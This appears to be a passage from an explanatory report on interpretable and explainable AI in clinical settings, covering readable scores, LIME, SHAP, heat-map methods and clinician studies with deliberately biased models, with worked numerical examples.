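The inputs remain difficult to check. Barnett and colleagues say their explanations have perfect fidelity, but this applies only to the network's last steps. A clinician can see that the network treats two recordings as alike, but has to guess whether that is because of their amplitude, their rhythm or something irrelevant. Barnett and colleagues acknowledge this limit. With 2HELPS2B, anyone can check the addition, but the score still depends on someone recognising the EEG patterns correctly. Checking that takes an expert, and experts disagree. In Barnett and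 colleagues' data, two raters chose the same label only 52% of the time on average.

### Whether people catch more errors

*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) reports four experiments in which 3,800 members of the public estimated New York apartment prices with a model's help. Some participants saw the model's formula, which included $350,000 per bathroom and $1,000 per square foot. Others, an AI-only group, saw only its predictions. The researchers also varied whether the model used two inputs or eight. For nearly all the apartments, every group saw the same predictions, so differences in behaviour came from the display.

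In the first experiment, with 1,250 people, those who saw the two-input formula were best at guessing what the model would predict. They followed its predictions no more closely than people who saw an eight-input model without its formula, although they would have been more accurate if they had. The researchers then showed everyone a one-bedroom apartment with three bathrooms, which the model priced far too high because the bathrooms alone added $1.05 million. People who could see the formula corrected this error less than people who couldn't.

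The second experiment repeated the result with lower prices. In the third, participants estimated every price themselves before they saw the model, and the difference disappeared. The difference returned in the fourth, except among people who saw a warning that the apartment had an unusual combination of rooms. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspect that the extra numbers distracted people from the apartment itself. The results for the eight-input formula fit this account, since people who saw it made the least accurate estimates in the first two experiments.

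The participants were members of the public with little at stake, and a nurse may spot an unusual patient more easily than they spotted an unusual apartment. Still, the study is strong evidence against assuming that readers of a formula will notice its mistakes. Readability did help the researchers, who knew which apartments the model would misprice because they had read its formula and seen how much each bathroom added to the predicted price. People with time to study a model may benefit from readability much more than people using it on one case after another.

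Barnett and colleagues tested their EEG network with people closer to its intended users. Eight of the 13 people they invited, including a nurse, an EEG technician and several doctors, completed the study. None was an EEG specialist. Each classified the same 100 recordings twice, two weeks apart, once with the AI and once without, in random order. With the AI, average accuracy rose from 47% to 71%, and the time per recording rose from 25 to 32 seconds.

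That is a large gain, but the display contained both a matching prototype and a bar chart of the model's probabilities for each class. No group saw the probabilities alone, so the whole improvement could have come from the prediction. Users' comments give some support to this possibility. One user found it useful "to have the probabilities", and another thought the AI struggled most at finding comparable recordings.

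### A readable score in hospital use

Hospitals use 2HELPS2B to decide how long to monitor a patient with EEG. They score the first hour, and the recommended total is 1 hour for a score of 0, 12 hours for 1 and 24 hours for 2. *Validation of the 2HELPS2B Score for Inpatient Seizure Risk Prediction* tested the score on 2,111 patients and reported an AUC of 0.804, close to the original figure, and false-negative rates of 3% to 4% at these durations.

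Valaparla, Sharma and colleagues (2025) report in *Optimization of continuous EEG monitoring in the inpatient setting* that monitoring time for low-risk patients fell by 22.5% after three Texas hospital sites added the score, the risk and the recommended duration to their EEG reports. That figure matches the drop from the longest month before the change (28 hours) to the shortest month after it (21.7 hours). Averaged over all the months, the fall is about 16%. All 18 patients who had seizures after the change had scored above 2, which is reassuring. But doctors still monitored patients with 0 points for 16.4 hours on average, although the recommended duration for them is one hour.

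This was a small before-and-after study, and the doctors received a recommendation along with the score. An unreadable model with the same recommendation might have shortened monitoring just as much. The points table is practical because a specialist can work out the score by hand from an EEG report, but this also makes the score easy to use for the wrong purpose. In *Association of the 2HELPS2B Score With Impaired Recovery of Consciousness*, Roosemberg, Bolaños and colleagues (2026) tried the score on 33 patients who had not woken after sedation. Higher scores were associated with poorer recovery, but the authors warn that the score was not designed to predict recovery.

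### When to choose a readable model

A developer should try a readable model first when the inputs are a modest number of measurements that users already understand, such as vital signs or a credit history. To learn how much performance is lost by using a readable model, the developer has to build the best readable model and the best unreadable one on the same data, allowing the readable one a few interactions between inputs. If they perform about equally well, the readable model is the better choice, even without proof that it improves decisions, because developers and auditors can find its faults by reading it and don't have to test whether a separate explanation describes it accurately. For images and signals, a prototype network is worth trying and comparing in the same way, but its users still need evidence that the similarities it finds make medical sense.

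The choice is harder when the unreadable model is clearly more accurate. Suppose two deterioration scores each raise 100 alerts, and the readable one finds 20 patients who are getting worse while the unreadable one finds 24. The hospital should choose the readable score only if a trial shows that nurses using it respond well enough to make up for finding four fewer patients. The apartment experiments give little reason to expect such a result.

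## Computing how much each input contributed

A hospital that picks an unreadable model because it finds more patients still has to explain the alerts to its nurses. For tables and patient records, the explanation is usually a feature attribution, and the choices made in computing it can change which factor comes first on the screen. The invented deterioration score is a good place to see this, because anyone can check the results against its formula:

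score = 5 + 10R + 15P + 5G + 20RP

As before, R is fast breathing, P is low blood pressure and G is age over 75. A patient with all three scores 55.

The simplest method removes one factor at a time and records how far the score drops. With normal blood pressure the patient would score 20, a drop of 35. With normal breathing the score would be 25, a drop of 30, and a younger patient would score 50, a drop of 5. The drops sum to 70, although the patient is only 50 points above someone with no risk factors. Removing either abnormal sign also removes the 20 points for their interaction, so the method counts those points twice. Each drop correctly shows how the score would change without that factor, but the drops can't be used as shares of the score.

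### LIME: a simple formula fitted near the case

LIME, which Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced, changes several inputs at once. It has four steps:

1. Make many altered copies of the case, each with a random selection of inputs switched off or changed.
2. Run the model on every copy.
3. Give each copy a weight of exp(−D²/σ²), where D is its distance from the original case and σ sets how quickly the weight falls with distance.
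4. Fit a linear formula with only a few inputs to the model's outputs, so that errors on heavily weighted copies count most.

The coefficients of the fitted formula are the explanation. The invented patient has only eight possible copies, including the original. If the weight halves with each sign switched off, the best-fitting formula is about −3.9 + 23.3R + 28.3P + 5G. It gives the patient 52.8 instead of 55 because a linear formula cannot represent the interaction. If the weight fell to a ninth with each change, the coefficients would be 28, 33 and 5, close to the drops from removing one factor at a time. If all copies counted equally, they would be 20, 25 and 5. Users cannot tell from the bars which weighting produced them.

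LIME can help developers find faults that a model's accuracy on test data doesn't reveal. Ribeiro and colleagues used it on a program that sorted newsgroup posts into "Christianity" and "Atheism" with 94% accuracy on test data. For one post, the most influential words included "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which have nothing to do with religion. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those were in the atheism class. Ribeiro and colleagues also warn that a linear formula may not describe the model well if the model is highly nonlinear even close to the case. They suggest measuring how well the formula fits the altered copies and showing users the result.

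### SHAP: averaging over every order

SHAP divides up the difference between the prediction and a baseline. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, took the rule for doing this from game theory, where Shapley values share out a payoff among players who achieve more together than apart. Start with a baseline patient who has no risk factors and scores 5, then add the real patient's factors one by one and note how much each adds. The amounts depend on the order, so SHAP averages over all the orders:

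| Order of adding | Fast breathing adds | Low blood pressure adds | Over 75 adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| R, P, G | 10 | 35 | 5 |
| R, G, P | 10 | 35 | 5 |
| G, R, P | 10 | 35 | 5 |
| P, R, G | 30 | 15 | 5 |
| P, G, R | 30 | 15 | 5 |
| G, P, R | 30 | 15 | 5 |
| **Average** | **20** | **25** | **5** |

The averages sum to 50, the difference between 55 and 5. In each order, the extra 20 points go to whichever of the two interacting signs comes later. Each sign comes later in half the orders, so its average includes 10 of those points.

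The Shapley formula reaches the same answer without listing the orders:

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (M − |S| − 1)! / M! ] × [ f(S with i) − f(S) ]

Here φᵢ is the value for input i, M is the number of inputs, and the sum runs over every set S of the other inputs. |S| is the size of the set, and f(S) is the model's output when only the inputs in S have the patient's values. The fraction is the share of orders in which exactly the inputs in S come before i. For low blood pressure, the sets are the empty set, R alone, G alone, and R with G together, so the value is 15/3 + 35/6 + 15/6 + 35/3 = 25.

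Lundberg and Lee show that, among methods that explain a prediction as a sum of contributions, only Shapley values have three properties together. The contributions add up to the prediction, a missing input contributes zero, and an input's contribution never falls when the model changes to rely on it more. This is a good argument for the averaging used in Shapley values, but it doesn't show what the model should receive in place of a missing input, and that choice can matter more than the averaging.

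With 31 inputs, like the Stanford model, there are more than two billion sets, too many to run for every alert. A version called KernelSHAP runs a sample of them and fits a linear formula, much as LIME does. Its weights are different, though. For a copy with k of the M inputs present, the weight is

(M − 1) / [ (M choose k) × k × (M − k) ]

The copies with every input present and with none present get infinite weight, so the formula must match the prediction and the baseline exactly. Lundberg and Lee prove that these weights produce Shapley values, and they criticise LIME for choosing its weights by rule of thumb.

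### Faster methods for tree models

Many models for tabular data combine the outputs of hundreds of decision trees. *Consistent Individualized Feature Attribution for Tree Ensembles* (Lundberg, Erion and Lee, 2018) gives an algorithm for these models that needs no sampling. Where a tree splits on a missing input, the algorithm follows both branches and weights them by how many training cases went each way. It goes through each tree once for all sets of inputs, tracking what share of the sets of each size reaches each end point. Its computing time therefore grows with the square of the tree's depth, while the time for the direct calculation doubles with every extra input. A model with 1,000 trees of depth 10 and 100 inputs took 0.08 seconds to explain.

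TreeInterpreter is a simpler method for the same kind of model. According to the software's page, *treeinterpreter*, it breaks each prediction into a bias, which is the average prediction at the top of the tree, and a contribution from each input. It follows the patient's path down the tree and credits each change in the average prediction to the input used at that split. In effect, it considers the inputs in only one order, the order of the splits on that path.

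Lundberg and colleagues illustrate the problem with two small trees. In the first, the risk is 80 for a patient with both fever and cough and 0 for everyone else. The second is the same except that it adds 10 points for a cough, and because cough now matters more, the tree splits on it first. If all four combinations of symptoms are equally common, the contribution TreeInterpreter assigns to cough for a patient with both symptoms falls from 40 to 25, while the Shapley value for cough rises from 30 to 35.

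### The same patient against other baselines

The baseline can change the ranking even when the model, the patient and the method stay the same. Suppose the comparison is with a patient who already has low blood pressure, and so scores 20. Both patients have low blood pressure, so it gets 0. Fast breathing now always completes the pair and gets 30, and age gets 5:

| Method | Baseline score | Fast breathing | Low blood pressure | Over 75 | Sum |
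|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Removing one factor at a time | none | 30 | 35 | 5 | 70 |
| Shapley, against no risk factors | 5 | 20 | 25 | 5 | 50 |
| Shapley, against the average of all eight kinds of patient | 25 | 12.5 | 15 | 2.5 | 30 |
| Shapley, against low blood pressure only | 20 | 30 | 0 | 5 | 35 |

Low blood pressure goes from first place to last, although every row is arithmetically correct. It contributes 25 in the row that compares this patient's higher risk with that of someone with no signs, and 0 in the row that compares it with the risk of others with low blood pressure. A nurse who saw the 0 without its baseline could reasonably conclude that blood pressure didn't matter.

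Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, survey these methods and conclude that every attribution depends on assumptions. They list common baselines, including a row of zeros, the population average and a sample of real cases. Developers often use zeros for convenience, even though a blood pressure of zero in a patient record would mean the patient was dead.

### Correlated inputs and impossible patients

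Attributions become ambiguous when inputs carry the same information. For example, a model might add 15 points for low blood pressure and use no other input. Half the patients on the ward have low blood pressure, and the same half are dizzy. For one of these patients, SHAP can fill in missing inputs in two ways. The marginal method draws them from other patients regardless of the known inputs, and attributes 7.5 points to blood pressure and 0 to dizziness. The conditional method draws only values that fit the known inputs, and attributes 3.75 points to each, although the model never uses dizziness.

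Lundberg and Lee define SHAP with conditional values, but their practical estimates usually assume that inputs are independent, which makes them marginal. Marginal values seem better for finding out what a model used, because they give zero to an unused input. However, computing them involves running the model on patients who don't exist, such as a dizzy patient with normal blood pressure on this ward. With real records, the method might combine one patient's upper blood-pressure reading with another's lower reading, and the lower reading could exceed the upper. LIME has the same problem when it changes inputs independently. The model learned nothing about such cases, so its outputs for them can be arbitrary, yet they still affect the explanation. *Fooling LIME and SHAP* (Slack, Hilgard and colleagues, 2019) showed that a developer can even build a model so that these methods give a misleading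 picture of it.

Correlation also makes explanations change when developers retrain a model. If two inputs are nearly interchangeable, one training run may rely on the first and the next run on the second, with the same accuracy. In *The Attribution Impossibility*, Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026) found unstable importance rankings in 68% of 77 public datasets. They also gave a computer-checked proof that no ranking of such inputs can reflect each model, stay the same after retraining and avoid ties. Their example is a credit model in which the top factor alternates between income and debt-to-income ratio, so the reason on a refusal letter could depend on the random seed used in training. The result concerns an input's importance over all cases, so it doesn't show how often a particular applicant's letter would change, which a lender should check before sending letters based on attributions.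 Averaging over 25 or more models brought reversals below 1%, but it reports interchangeable inputs as tied. The average also describes a group of models, and the lender may be using only one of them.

### Variation between runs

LIME and KernelSHAP rely on random samples, so they can give different numbers when run again on the same patient and model. *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) was an early paper to point out this uncertainty in LIME. In *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations*, Patel (2026) measured how much both methods varied for 120 people in US census data, using a model that predicts whether someone earns over $50,000. LIME was 2.5 to 4.6 times less consistent across repeated runs than KernelSHAP. The study gave the two methods different amounts of computation, so the comparison applies only to these settings.

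Patel also replaced each person's exact age with the midpoint of an age band, without retraining the model. Depending on the bands, 45% to 94% of people had a large change in the SHAP value for age while their predicted class stayed the same. The ranking of the inputs barely changed. For a fixed model, the ranking may therefore be more reliable than the size of each contribution, and showing contributions to a decimal place overstates their precision.

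The units can also mislead readers. Patel's SHAP values were in probability, while the LIME coefficients were slopes, measuring the change in the prediction per standard deviation of an input. A bar of 0.1 therefore means different things in the two charts, even if they have the same colours and layout.

### What an attribution doesn't tell the user

A large attribution doesn't show that changing the input would help the patient, as in the HIV clinician's example of homelessness. Attributions can also mislead readers about the model itself. The patient's low blood pressure gets an attribution of 0 against the baseline that also has low blood pressure, yet replacing it with a normal reading would cut the score from 55 to 20.

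Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, prove a general result of this kind for methods that are complete and linear. A method is complete if its attributions add up to the prediction minus the average prediction for the baseline. It is linear if, when a model adds up separate effects, each input's attribution depends only on its own effect. SHAP has both properties, as does Integrated Gradients, a method that adds up the model's sensitivity along a path from the baseline to the case.

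The theorem makes two assumptions about the model and data:

- The input can vary continuously around the patient's value, and the baseline includes values outside the range the user is asking about.
- The type of model is flexible enough to combine any behaviour inside that range with simple bends outside it, as neural networks of reasonable size can.

Now suppose a user wants to tell from the attribution whether raising the input would raise or lower the output. Under these assumptions, in the worst case over the possible models,

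sensitivity + specificity ≤ 1

Sensitivity and specificity are the probabilities of correctly identifying each of the two kinds of model. They also add up to 1 for a coin flip, so using the attribution is not guaranteed to work better than guessing.

Two models that score patients on breathing rate alone show why. The patient takes 30 breaths a minute and the baseline patient takes 15. In model A, the score rises steadily from 10 at 15 breaths to 40 at 30, and keeps rising. In model B, it rises from 10 at 15 breaths to 60 at 25, then falls, passing through 40 at 30. Completeness gives breathing rate an attribution of 40 − 10 = 30 in both models. But slightly faster breathing would raise the score in model A and lower it in model B, so the attribution doesn't show which way the score would move.

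This worst-case result doesn't mean that attributions mislead about every model. For a linear model, they give the right direction. The theorem also doesn't apply to the invented score, because its inputs can only be 0 or 1. SHAP has both completeness and linearity, so the theorem doesn't show that the two are incompatible, contrary to what Caraker and colleagues report.

Bilodeau and colleagues tested whether attributions fail on ordinary models by training ten neural networks on each of eight datasets, five of tables and three of images. They used attributions to judge whether raising an input would raise the output, and whether the output was sensitive to the input. SHAP and Integrated Gradients performed close to random guessing in almost all the tests. LIME and simple gradients, which use only the model's behavior near the case being explained, sometimes did much better on tables, but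 no method did well on images. These results are strong evidence against using SHAP to answer what-if questions about neural networks. They are weaker evidence about tree models, which the experiments left out.

Bilodeau and colleagues recommend running the model repeatedly with changed inputs. In their example with ten inputs, about 20,000 runs would detect over 90% of real sensitivities with no false alarms, provided the output can't change faster than a known limit. But a user with one specific question, such as what the score would be at 20 breaths a minute, needs only one run.

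### When methods disagree

Because the methods make different assumptions, they often give different explanations of the same prediction. In *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022), 84% of the data scientists interviewed said they encountered these disagreements in their daily work.

Jesus, Bento and colleagues (2021), in *How can I choose an explainer?*, measured the disagreement in a working system that scores online payments for fraud. The model had 111 inputs, and each explanation, which professional fraud analysts then used in reviewing payments, showed the six with the largest contributions:

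| Methods compared | Displayed factors in common |
|---|---|
| SHAP and TreeInterpreter | 53.0% |
| LIME and SHAP | 41.0% |
| LIME and TreeInterpreter | 23.5% |

Two random selections of six factors would have about 5% in common, so the methods were detecting something real about the model. But even the closest pair differed on nearly three factors out of six. LIME's explanations also varied little from payment to payment. They included only 34 different inputs across all the payments, compared with 89 for SHAP and 107 for TreeInterpreter. One input appeared in 89.7% of LIME's explanations, so an analyst would learn little about a particular payment from seeing it listed.

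Agreement between two methods wouldn't prove their explanations right, because both can share a faulty assumption. Disagreement doesn't always matter to the user, either. *Evaluation of Popular XAI Applied to Clinical Prediction Models* (2023) points out that vital signs depend on one another, so different lists can describe the same kind of deterioration. One list might put fast breathing first and another low oxygen, but a nurse would check the patient's lungs either way.

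No method has proved clearly best for all uses in comparisons. In *Evaluation of explainable artificial intelligence techniques*, de Lima and Pisani (2026) got better results from SHAP on three sets of card-payment data, while LIME took less time once it was set up. In one of those datasets, 28 of the 30 inputs are mathematical blends of the original data, with names like V1 and V2, so even an accurate explanation based on them could mean nothing to a fraud analyst.

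### How clinicians respond to conflicting explanations

Rahman, Delaforce and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Explanations in AI-Generated Alerts*, showed conflicting explanations to seven doctors and seven nurses from Australian intensive care. The explanations were for a prototype that predicted, up to eight hours ahead, that a patient would set off the hospital's early warning score. For each of two patients, participants saw the top three factors from each of two explanation methods. For one patient, one method's top factor was the vital sign that later triggered the alarm, but the other method's list did not include it. For the other patient, both lists included the triggering sign but ranked it differently.

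The clinicians weren't greatly worried about the conflicts, as long as the alerts were accurate. Most said that an alert should prompt them to examine the patient and consider the wider context, and three said that different explanations could lead to the same decision. Six trusted accurate predictions more than accurate explanations. A senior nurse would take an alert seriously "even if the explanation's not that great". But three participants warned that ambiguous factors could cause confusion. One doctor preferred a method because "it fits with my ground truth", which is a judgement of plausibility, not fidelity.

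This is only limited reassurance, because every prediction in the scenarios was correct. Most of Stanford's alerts are false, and a misleading explanation could do the most harm by persuading a nurse to believe one of them. The study also recorded clinicians' comments on a prototype, not their decisions. And the method that missed the triggering vital sign may still have described the model correctly, because the model might have predicted the deterioration from other signs hours earlier.

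### Choosing and stating the baseline

The user's question should determine the baseline. An explanation of why a patient is at more risk than others on the ward should compare the patient with a sample of current ward patients. If the nurse wants to know what has changed, the patient's own earlier readings are a better baseline. Suppose the invented patient had low blood pressure but normal breathing an hour ago and scored 25. Fast breathing accounts for the whole 30-point rise since then, and knowing this is more useful to the nurse than a comparison with a healthy person.

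Real cases make better baselines than an average row. Patel used 40 real people because averaging the numerical codes for occupations could produce a code that matches no occupation. Developers should choose the baseline before looking at the explanations, so that they don't pick whichever one makes the model look sensible. They should then try a few reasonable alternatives on past cases. If the top factor often changes with the baseline, the display should show the comparison prominently or leave out the ranking.

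Before release, the developers should rerun any method that uses sampling, increasing the sample size until the top factors stay the same between runs. If inputs are strongly correlated, one combined bar for the group is safer than separate bars, because their order may reverse when the model is retrained. The documentation should record the method, the baseline cases, how missing inputs are filled in, and the units.

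The screen can show the baseline in one sentence: "Risk is 55%, compared with 5% for a patient with none of these signs." The contributions can follow, but the Shapley values of 25, 20 and 5 still don't show that two of the signs interact. Lundberg and colleagues' SHAP interaction values separate joint effects from individual ones. For this patient, they are 10 points for fast breathing, 15 for low blood pressure, 5 for age and 20 for the two signs together, as in the formula.

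Developers also have to choose which output to explain. The nurse is responding to an alert, which is either on or off. If developers apply the method to the alert (1 for on, 0 for off) instead of the score, fast breathing and low blood pressure each get 0.5 and age gets 0, so age correctly drops off the list.

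## Producing heat maps for medical images

The attributions in the last section work for patient records because each input has a name. An X-ray shrunk to 320 by 320 pixels has 102,400 inputs, and a ranked list of pixels would be useless, so developers use a heat map instead. It shows doctors roughly which areas of the image influenced the model's output, but they still have to work out which features in those areas mattered.

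### Grad-CAM

A convolutional network, a common kind for medical images, looks for patterns it learned in training. For each pattern it produces a feature map, a grid of numbers recording how strongly the pattern appears in each part of the image. Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, build the heat map from the network's last feature maps, where the patterns are complex enough to resemble parts of objects but still have a location. The method has two steps:

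1. For each feature map, calculate how much the score for the diagnosis would change if the value in each cell rose slightly. This is the gradient. Its average over all the cells is the feature map's weight: αₖ = (1/Z) Σᵢⱼ ∂y/∂Aᵏᵢⱼ
2. Multiply each feature map by its weight, add the results and replace negative values with zero: heat map = max(0, Σₖ αₖAᵏ)

Here y is the score, Aᵏ is feature map number k, and Z is the number of cells in it. As an example, take two feature maps of two cells by two, [1, 0; 0, 2] and [0, 3; 1, 0], whose gradients average 0.5 and −0.2:

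| Cell | Map 1 | Map 2 | 0.5 × map 1 − 0.2 × map 2 | Heat map |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top left | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Top right | 0 | 3 | −0.6 | 0 |
| Bottom left | 0 | 1 | −0.2 | 0 |
| Bottom right | 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

The heat map is [0.5, 0; 0, 1], with the strongest colour at the bottom right. Selvaraju and colleagues set negative values to zero because they probably belong to other classes and because keeping them made the maps worse at locating objects. But this also hides evidence against the diagnosis. The top right cell lowered the score by more than the top left cell raised it, yet it appears on the map to have had no effect.

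The software then stretches the grid over the whole image. A typical grid has 14 by 14 cells, so on an X-ray 2,000 pixels wide each cell covers a square about 143 pixels across. The smooth edges of the coloured areas come from the stretching and don't follow anything in the patient's chest.

Many networks end by averaging each feature map and applying one linear formula. *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?* (Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria, 2026) points out that the heat map for such a network is an exact breakdown of the score by location. In the example, the values before the negatives are removed add up to 0.5 − 0.6 − 0.2 + 1 = 0.7, which would be the network's score minus a constant. A high score and a vivid map therefore give a doctor only one piece of evidence.

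### Integrated gradients and occlusion

Integrated gradients works on individual pixels. A plain gradient can miss an important pixel when the score has stopped responding to it. Suppose the score rises from 0 to 1 as a pixel's brightness goes from 0 to 1, then stays at 1 up to a brightness of 2. At 2 the gradient is zero, although the pixel accounts for the whole score. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, solve this by starting from a baseline, usually a black image, and changing it in small steps into the real one. They average each pixel's gradient over the steps and multiply by its total change in brightness. In the example this gives 0.5 × 2 = 1, which is the pixel's full contribution. The calculation takes 20 to 300 runs of the network. With a black baseline, however, a black pixel always gets zero, which is awkward for chest X-rays because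 air looks dark on them and a collapsed lung can appear as extra dark space.

Occlusion is the easiest of the three to understand. For each patch of the image, the software covers the patch, runs the network again and records how far the score falls. A 14-by-14 grid takes 196 extra runs, while Grad-CAM needs one run forward and part of one backward. Occlusion measures a real change in the output, but it has the same weakness as removing one factor at a time from a patient record. If both lungs show pneumonia, covering either one may barely change the score, and the map will be faint on both sides. The network can also give a partly covered X-ray an arbitrary score, as with the impossible patients in the last section.

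Which method looks best depends on the test. *Saliency-driven explainable deep learning in medical imaging* kept only the highest-ranked parts of chest X-rays and measured how well they preserved the network's prediction. Integrated gradients scored 0.711, parts chosen at random scored 0.683, and Grad-CAM scored 0.594, even though Grad-CAM's maps had looked more focused to the researchers.

### What the colours leave out

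A heat map marks a region of an image but doesn't identify which feature there mattered. If the map for pneumonia covers the base of the right lung, the network may have responded to a cloudy patch, the edge of the diaphragm or a wire lying across the chest. The map also doesn't explain why the network called the patch pneumonia rather than fluid or collapsed lung tissue. These can appear in the same spot, so the map can mark the correct location even when the diagnosis is wrong.

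A heat map can also look right when the network has reached the correct diagnosis for a bad reason. A network might learn to recognise a collapsed lung by the drain that doctors insert to treat it. Its map would mark the correct side of the chest, which might reassure a doctor, but the network would probably miss patients who had not yet been treated.

### How well maps match radiologists' markings

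Researchers compare heat maps with radiologists' markings in two main ways. The hit rate is the share of maps whose strongest point falls inside the area the radiologist marked. Overlap, or intersection over union, is the area shared by the map and the radiologist's outline divided by the total area they cover together. If the map covers six squares and the outline covers four, with two in common, the overlap is 2/8, or 0.25.

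*Benchmarking saliency methods for chest X-ray interpretation* (Saporta, Gui and colleagues, 2021) tested seven methods, including the three above, on ten findings. Two radiologists drew the reference outlines, and three others marked the same X-rays for comparison. Grad-CAM generally did best of the seven methods, but on average its overlap was 26.6% worse than the second group's and its hit rate was 29.4% worse. It did worst on small or irregular findings, and for lung lesions its overlap was 76.2% worse. Its overlap was better than the second group's on two findings, both involving areas of lung without their normal air.

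The network recognised X-rays containing medical devices, such as tubes and pacemakers, almost perfectly, with an AUC of 0.969, but the heat map's strongest point fell on the device only 35.7% of the time. Either the network relied on something else in the image or the map misrepresented what the network used. Saporta and colleagues stress that a localisation test can't show which explanation is right, so a hospital could reject a good model because its heat map was inaccurate.

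Newer results are no better. On 520 findings from the same collection of X-rays, Chapagai and colleagues report a Grad-CAM hit rate of 57.5% for a convolutional network and 38.1% for a vision transformer, a newer type of image model. The hit rate for radiologists was 88.8%.

Even these scores may overstate how well the maps locate findings, because some findings are nearly always in the same place. *Rethinking weakly supervised localization on chest radiographs* (Qiu, 2026) compared a box around the strongest area of each map with a box of the same size placed elsewhere. For an enlarged heart, a box in a fixed position passed a lenient overlap test on every X-ray. Grad-CAM and a closely related method beat the moved boxes on only two to four of the other seven findings in that dataset. In a second dataset, the two methods beat the moved boxes on two or three findings, while radiologists'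 own markings did so on four to seven.

The scores also depend on the cut-off the researcher sets for the box. When Qiu raised it from 50% to 75% of the map's range for the related method, the typical box shrank from 5.9 to 1.45 times the size of the radiologist's. The share of boxes passing a lenient overlap test rose from 53% to 59%, while the share passing a strict one fell from 14% to 6%. The maps had not changed, so a small difference between two published scores may mean very little.

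A heat map can also agree with radiologists without being faithful to the classifier it is supposed to explain. Qiu built a new kind of map by combining the classifier's own map with one from a second network that had not been trained on diagnoses. The combined map overlapped the boxes radiologists drew better than the standard methods did, but it was the least faithful to the classifier.

### Whether a plausible map means a correct prediction

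A map that locates disease poorly could still be useful if it looked wrong whenever the prediction was wrong. To test this, Chapagai and colleagues trained two networks at one American hospital and ran them there, at a second American hospital and at two hospitals in Hanoi. Between 47% and 66% of the networks' reported findings were false, depending on the network and the place, so there were many errors to detect.

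The researchers scored each map by how concentrated its colour was on the chest. If 90% of the colour lies in the chest area and that area fills 60% of the image, the score is 0.9/0.6 = 1.5. For the convolutional network, typical scores were between 1.55 and 1.67 for correct and false findings alike. At the training hospital, the map score ranked a correct finding above a false one 48% of the time, about the same as guessing, while the network's confidence did so 65% of the time. The maps still depended on what the networks had learned, since they changed when the researchers reset the final layers.

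In Hanoi the map score was more useful, at 62%, but confidence was still better, at 69%. Keeping the more confident half of the convolutional network's findings there cut the share of false ones from 56.6% to 42.1%, while keeping the half with the highest map scores cut it only to 50.3%. Combining the two scores made the results worse. At the training hospital, findings with more concentrated maps had been slightly more likely to be wrong, so an error detector tuned there treated concentration as a sign of error, when in Hanoi it was a sign that the finding was correct.

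This is good evidence against using such a score as an automatic alarm. It is weaker evidence about doctors, who might notice things the score ignores, such as colour on the wrong lung or over a rib. No doctors took part in the study.

### A trial with deliberately biased models

Sarah Jabbour and colleagues at the University of Michigan tested clinicians in a randomised trial published in the medical journal JAMA in 2023. According to The Hospitalist, 457 hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states completed an online survey about patients with acute respiratory failure. Each participant read nine short case descriptions, which included symptoms, examination findings, laboratory results and a chest X-ray. For each patient, they judged separately whether pneumonia, heart failure and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD) were present.

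Clinicians assessed the first two vignettes without AI, to measure their unaided accuracy. The next six vignettes came with a model's predictions, and the last came with advice from a hypothetical colleague. To directly compare AI support with and without explanations, the researchers randomly assigned 231 clinicians to see the predictions alone and 226 to see them with heat maps.

Both groups saw some predictions from a standard model and some from models that the researchers had deliberately made biased. Malcom and Smith, in *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, describe one that gave a high likelihood of pneumonia to any patient aged 80 or over. Its heat maps highlighted irrelevant signs of age, such as low bone density. The accuracies below are from AuntMinnie's *AI imaging bias reduces diagnostic accuracy*:

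| What clinicians saw | Diagnostic accuracy | Change from no AI (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 73% | |
| Standard model, prediction only | 75.9% | +2.9 |
| Standard model, prediction and heat map | 77.4% | +4.4 |
| Biased model, prediction only | 61.7% | −11.3 |
| Biased model, prediction and heat map | 63.9% | −9.1 |

Compared with predictions alone, the maps raised clinicians' accuracy by 1.5 percentage points with the standard model and 2.2 with the biased ones, and the second difference was not statistically significant. The biased predictions led clinicians to get about 11 more diagnoses wrong out of every 100, and adding the maps reduced that number by about two. The biased predictions mainly lowered specificity, meaning that clinicians diagnosed conditions the patients didn't have.

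The researchers had tried to make the maps easy to read. Jabbour told The Hospitalist that the biased models' maps lay entirely on areas unrelated to the illness, and that the team had expected participants to notice this and disregard the predictions. One likely reason they didn't is that a clinician had to see that the colour lay over bone, and then realise that the model was using bone as a clue to the patient's age. A sentence stating that the prediction depended on age would have made the fault much clearer. Many participants also had no reason to look for such a fault, since 66.7% didn't know that AI could be biased by patients' demographics.

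### Objections to the trial

Sharper heat maps would help with small lesions, but they would probably not have helped here, because the biased models' maps were already far from the relevant areas. The quality of the maps is therefore a weaker objection than the choice of participants, who treat patients in hospital and don't read X-rays all day. Radiologists might have recognised that the colour was in the wrong place. Expertise may not be enough, though, since heat maps made the radiologists in the experiment mentioned earlier less likely to overrule a wrong prediction.

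The vignettes are a more serious limitation. Participants answered a web survey, with no patient to re-examine and no consequences if they were wrong. They might take more or less care on a ward. According to an editorial published with the trial, time pressure is likely to make automation bias worse. Six cases also gave participants little chance to learn that some predictions were unreliable. A doctor who used the same system for months might learn to distrust it for older patients.

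The maps may have helped a little, even though the effect was not statistically significant. But a hospital that relied on them to protect patients from a biased model would need an effect several times larger than the one observed. Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues (2026), in *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, likewise found clearer evidence that attribution maps improve clinicians' opinions of a system than that they improve decisions.

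### Hiding the wrong predictions

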